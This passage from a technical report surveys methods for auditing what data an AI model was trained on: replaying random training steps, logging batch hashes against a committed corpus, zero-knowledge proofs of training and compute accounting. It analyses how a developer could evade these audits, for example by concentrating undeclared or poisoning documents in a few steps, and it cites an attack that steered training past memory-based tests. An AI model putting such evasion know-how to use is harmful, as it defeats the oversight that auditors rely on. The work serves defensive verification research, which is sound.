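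The method needs an auditor who can see all the data, code and parameters, and who has hardware that can repeat parts of the run. The memory signal appeared in models of up to a billion parameters and grew stronger with size, but it was weaker near the end of training, when hidden data may matter most. *OVIG* also tested an attack by an informed attacker that steered training towards a chosen behaviour while barely changing the model's benchmark scores. The attack got past the memory-based tests in at least one setting.

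### Replaying random steps during the run

In 2026, Houjun Liu and Pratyusha Sharma described a system that records every training step and replays a few of them while the run is still going. Their *Training Witnesses* produces a certificate as follows:

1. Before a step, the software records a fingerprint of the model's parameters, a hash of the optimizer state (running averages that the training algorithm keeps) and hashes of the batch.
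2. The model trains on the batch, and the software records the same fingerprints for the result.
3. The software hashes everything recorded so far, including this step, to get a random-looking number. With a chance of 1%, the number selects the step for replay.
4. If so, the software restores the earlier state, runs the declared training procedure on the declared batch, and checks that the result matches the record.
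5. The software signs the record with a key that it uses only once, and links the record to the previous one.

The developer can't predict which steps the software will replay, because the selection depends on records the developer has already committed to. The developer also can't insert an extra batch between two steps, because the parameters after one step have to match those before the next. An auditor can recompute the finished model's fingerprint and check that it appears in the certificate, which confirms that the model came from that run.

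The software makes the fingerprint by multiplying each parameter matrix by a fixed random matrix with fewer columns and hashing the result. This is quick enough to do at every step. Changing the parameters without changing the product would require altering many parameters at once.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. When they split the largest model across two GPUs, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. That model was less than a third the size of the one O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text, and a commercial run would use thousands of GPUs.

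The certificate lets someone who has only the finished model check that a text they already hold, such as a test set, was not in the training batches. Verifying the full contents of the training data requires access to that data. In a corpus audit, outsiders could do the first check and the auditor could do the second.

Even the narrower check would let an outsider test guesses about a private corpus, just as unsalted leaves would, because the certificate includes rolling hashes of short passages. The project's website compares these hashes with known collections of text. The developer would probably have to show the certificate only to the auditor or leave the hashes out.

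The greatest weakness is the program that signs the records. It runs on the developer's computers, so the party being checked controls it. Liu and Sharma scrambled its code to make it hard to read or alter, and they assume that the developer can't forge its behaviour. They tested the assumption by giving an AI coding agent eight hours to produce a false but valid certificate, and it failed. They call this a minimal exercise and had no professional security audit. A large developer could assign skilled engineers to the problem for months. The assumption is reasonable for the academic leaderboards they designed the system for, but it is a weak basis for an audit in which a company has a lot to lose.

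The system also doesn't check where the initial parameters came from, so a run that started from an older model trained on unfiltered text would pass. Choi and colleagues propose deriving the initial parameters from the corpus root, which would prevent this for a model trained from scratch.

### Undeclared data in a few steps

Liu and Sharma inserted, removed and swapped training sequences. By replaying 1% of steps, they detected the changes almost every time when the changes were large enough to poison a model. But they spread the changes evenly across the run, and a developer trying to avoid detection would concentrate them in a few steps.

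Suppose the hypothetical developer uses batches of 4 million tokens, so that its run takes 138,000 steps. At 1,000 tokens each, 50,000 undeclared documents hold 50 million tokens and fill about 13 batches. The audit has a 1% chance of replaying each of these steps, so its chance of replaying at least one and catching the developer is only 1 − 0.99^13, or 12%. If the developer mixed the same documents into 300 batches, the chance of detection would be 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%.

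| Steps that contain undeclared documents | Undeclared share of each of these batches | Chance of detection with 1% of steps replayed | Replay rate for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 96% | 12% | 21% |
| 100 | 12.5% | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | 4% | 95% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1.25% | Above 99.9% | 0.3% |

The calculation assumes that a replay always exposes a step that used undeclared text. This is plausible because even one different document changes the optimizer state, which the replay compares in full.

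Replaying a fifth of all steps would take too much compute for a spot check. The software could instead vary the rate, for example by replaying 20% of the last 5% of steps and 1% of the rest. This would use about 2% of the training compute and catch 13 bad steps near the end of the run 94% of the time. The developer would then have to place the documents earlier, where later training on clean text might weaken their effect. Recording how far each step moved the parameters might also help, because a batch made up almost entirely of hazardous biology could stand out. Nobody has tested either idea on this system.

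Liu and Sharma suggest that a cheating developer would need about 100 full training runs to produce one that passes the checks, but a run with 13 bad steps would usually pass on the first attempt. Their rule that an abandoned run counts as a failure is still important, because the developer learns of a failed replay at once and could otherwise start again. The rule would be hard to apply to large training runs, which often crash for innocent reasons. The software would need to resume from the last recorded step and log the interruption.

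Replaying scattered single steps catches concentrated cheating much more reliably than replaying long stretches. The verifiers in *OVIG* rerun intervals of up to 2,000 steps, which sharply reduces the evidence the trainer must store. The hypothetical run would have 69 such intervals. Replaying one of them would give an auditor only a 1.4% chance of including at least one of 13 consecutive bad steps, compared with 17% for replaying 2,000 single steps chosen at random.

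The obstacle is storage, because replaying a training step requires a copy of the model from just before it. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a design for checking the pretraining of the largest models. The developer would keep the parameters from every step for a limited time. For a model with 405 billion parameters, Peigné and colleagues put each copy at 810 GB, so 100 steps take up 81 TB and all 138,000 would take about 112,000 TB. The method in *Training Witnesses* avoids this storage because the decision whether to replay a step is made immediately and the copy is then discarded, but this means the scrambled program has to choose and run the replays instead of the auditor.

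Different types of GPU round numbers slightly differently, so an honest replay on another type rarely gives exactly the same result. *OVIG* allows for this with a tolerance, based on how much the gradients (the calculated adjustments to the parameters) differed when the same training was run on several kinds of GPU. None of the attacks tested stayed within the tolerance and still changed the model's behaviour as intended. Verification added 14.3% to the computation. The tests covered only training applied to existing models, so they don't show how the tolerance would work during pretraining.

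### Checking every batch against the root

Replay shows whether a recorded batch was the one the model received. The auditor also has to check that the batch came from the committed corpus, which takes far less compute. The developer would log each batch like this:

1. Before training, it publishes the corpus root, the document count, the seed for the data order, and a hash of the procedure that turns documents into rows of tokens.
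2. At each step, it hashes the exact tokens that it feeds to the model and adds the hash to a batch log.
3. At regular intervals, for example every hour, it publishes the root of the batch log in a transparency log, so that it can't rewrite earlier entries.
4. After training, the auditor checks the batches against the corpus.

The log itself would be tiny. At 32 bytes per hash, 138,000 steps take up 4.4 MB.

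In the last step, the auditor could pick random batches and ask the developer to open them. A batch of 4 million tokens contains parts of about 3,300 documents, so the developer would supply about 13 MB of text and 3 MB of inclusion proofs. The auditor would verify each proof, rebuild the rows of tokens and compare their hash with the one in the log. But a 1% sample of batches would again have only a 12% chance of including any of the 13 with undeclared documents.

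The auditor doesn't need to sample here, because software can check the whole log. A program on a sealed computer at the developer's site would read all 460 million documents, confirm that they produce the published root, put them in the order given by the seed, rebuild every batch and compare the batch hashes with those in the log. Hashing the text is quick, and many processors can share the slower work of converting it to tokens. A single undeclared document would change the hash of its batch, and the program could report the mismatch without showing anyone the text. The check would also detect repeated documents and altered text.

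If a dishonest developer logs the batches it really used, the program finds text that isn't in the tree. If it logs clean batches and trains on others, replaying any of those steps gives the wrong result. Only the replay depends on chance, so the concentrated case remains the weak point.

The replay also needs a trustworthy record of what the training hardware did. Peigné and colleagues would get this record by placing a device called a network tap on the cables between the machines in a training cluster. The machines exchange data such as gradients, which depend on the batch. The tap hashes this traffic, and a later replay of the logged batch has to reproduce it. If the auditor owns and installs the tap, they don't have to trust the developer's software to record the traffic. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that also uses network taps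 to capture evidence and re-executes random samples of the recorded work on machines with no outside connection.

A tap on the network cable misses the traffic between GPUs inside one machine. Engineers would also have to work out exactly which packets correspond to which numbers in the training run. Peigné and colleagues list this among the open problems that must be solved for their design to work.

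### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

In principle, cryptography can remove the need to sample and to trust the developer's software. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a computation was done correctly and reveals nothing else about it. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) defines the kind a corpus audit would need, in which the developer proves that it correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset without disclosing either. If the developer had used a single undeclared document in one of 138,000 steps, it could not produce a valid proof.

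ZkAudit ties the committed corpus to the training run for small models. The developer publishes commitments to the data and the final parameters, proves each training step, and then answers audit requests by running an agreed program on the private data and proving that the result is correct. A hazard audit could use this to run a filter over every committed document without anyone reading the text. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that the proof doesn't protect against harmful data in the committed set, so the auditor would still have to judge how good the filter is.

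The difficulty is the size of the models. The table shows how far each system has got:

| System | What the developer proves | Largest model | Proving time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Every training step | An image classifier, VGG-11 | About 15 minutes per step |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | Every training step, then answers to audit requests | A compact image classifier and a small recommender system | 48 to 328 seconds per image; complete audits from $10 (recommender) and $108 (classifier) |
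| VeriLoRA | One step of adapter fine-tuning | 13 billion parameters | About 250 seconds |
| Peigné and colleagues | Sampled pretraining steps | Not yet built; designed for 405 billion parameters | Estimated 2% to 10% of training cost, plus proving |

Abbaszadeh and colleagues' figure comes from Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, and the one for VeriLoRA from Peigné and colleagues.

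Adapter fine-tuning leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of additional ones, so the developer has much less to prove. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls it the natural starting point, and notes that a developer can fold the proofs for individual steps into one certificate for the whole run. The scheme of Akgül and colleagues takes this approach. The proof fails if the developer swaps in data that the declared policy doesn't allow, skips or reorders updates, or exceeds a quota. Such a proof could cover a developer's last round of training, but it can't show what the original parameters learned during pretraining.

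Peigné and colleagues cite an estimate that proofs for full pretraining would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. At that rate, proofs for a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. Part of the problem is that existing proof systems work with whole numbers, while GPUs use rounded decimals, so the developer has to prove a slightly different calculation from the one its chips performed.

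Peigné and colleagues would reduce the computation by proving only samples and by checking the rounding that the chips use. The developer first publishes a hash of its training procedure, its initial parameters and the Merkle root of its dataset. The auditor then picks random positions in the dataset, and the developer trains for one step on the documents there and proves that it did so correctly. This ties the committed corpus to the real training software before the main run begins. During the run, the auditor can demand similar proofs for any step it chooses. But an auditor who challenges 1% of the steps has a 12% chance of catching at least one of 13 bad steps, the same as with sampled replays.

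The design would also let a developer prove claims about its data, such as that a public classifier flags less than a stated share of the corpus. The proposed method samples the dataset and applies Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for the error of an average that works much better for common events than rare ones. If the classifier flagged nothing in a sample of 276,000 documents, the formula would put the upper limit on the flagged share at about 0.23%, which is more than a million documents in the hypothetical corpus. The rule of three would put the limit at about 5,000 documents, so an auditor should insist on a method suited to rare events.

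Peigné and colleagues expect a deployable prototype in about 36 months, but they have not yet measured anything at scale, and their paper lists 13 open problems. One is a proof of backpropagation, the calculation that produces the gradients, for a model of at least a million parameters. They say nobody has demonstrated this. They presumably mean with the chips' own arithmetic, since they acknowledge that earlier systems using whole numbers handled larger models. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as several leading models do.

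Other work proves facts about the finished model. In a method by Liang and colleagues, the developer commits to the model's parameters before the auditor chooses test passages, then proves the model's loss on those passages. In their tests, proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model of 13 billion parameters, and this time does not depend on how long the model was trained. An auditor could use the method to learn how well a secret model predicts hazardous text. But a high loss, like the model's answers, is weak evidence that the developer filtered such text from the corpus.

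### Accounting for computing power

A developer might also train the model in a separate run that appears in no log. To rule this out, the auditor has to account for how the developer's chips were used. If declared work makes up nearly all the computing the chips did, little is left for secret training.

Choi and colleagues designed their tests as part of a larger framework in which chips occasionally save a snapshot of the parameters in their memory, developers keep enough records to explain the run behind each snapshot, and inspectors monitor the chip supply so that nobody can build up a large hidden stock. A snapshot that no declared run explains would be evidence of secret training. Peigné and colleagues add a running total of computing operations to the proof for each step, so that the declared run can't exceed a preset limit.

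Most data centres also run finished models for customers, which uses a lot of computing power and involves confidential text. An auditor needs to know that this work isn't secret training, ideally without seeing it. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that work for customers naturally has a property that large-scale training necessarily lacks, and introduces protocols for checking whether a data centre's workloads have it.

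This kind of accounting can limit large amounts of undeclared training but not small ones. If the records accounted for all but 1% of the computing used in the hypothetical run, the remainder would be enough to train on 5.5 billion tokens, or about 4.6 million average documents. Detecting the 50 million tokens in the example above would require records accurate to one part in 11,000. Less accurate records could still reveal a full second run on the unfiltered corpus, or months of earlier training that the developer had left out of its transcript.

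Fine-tuning would be very hard to detect from compute use. O'Brien and colleagues' hostile fine-tuning took only 34 GPU-hours. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 GPUs, which together can do 34 GPU-hours of work in about seven seconds. If compute grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the same fine-tuning of that model would take those GPUs about seven minutes.
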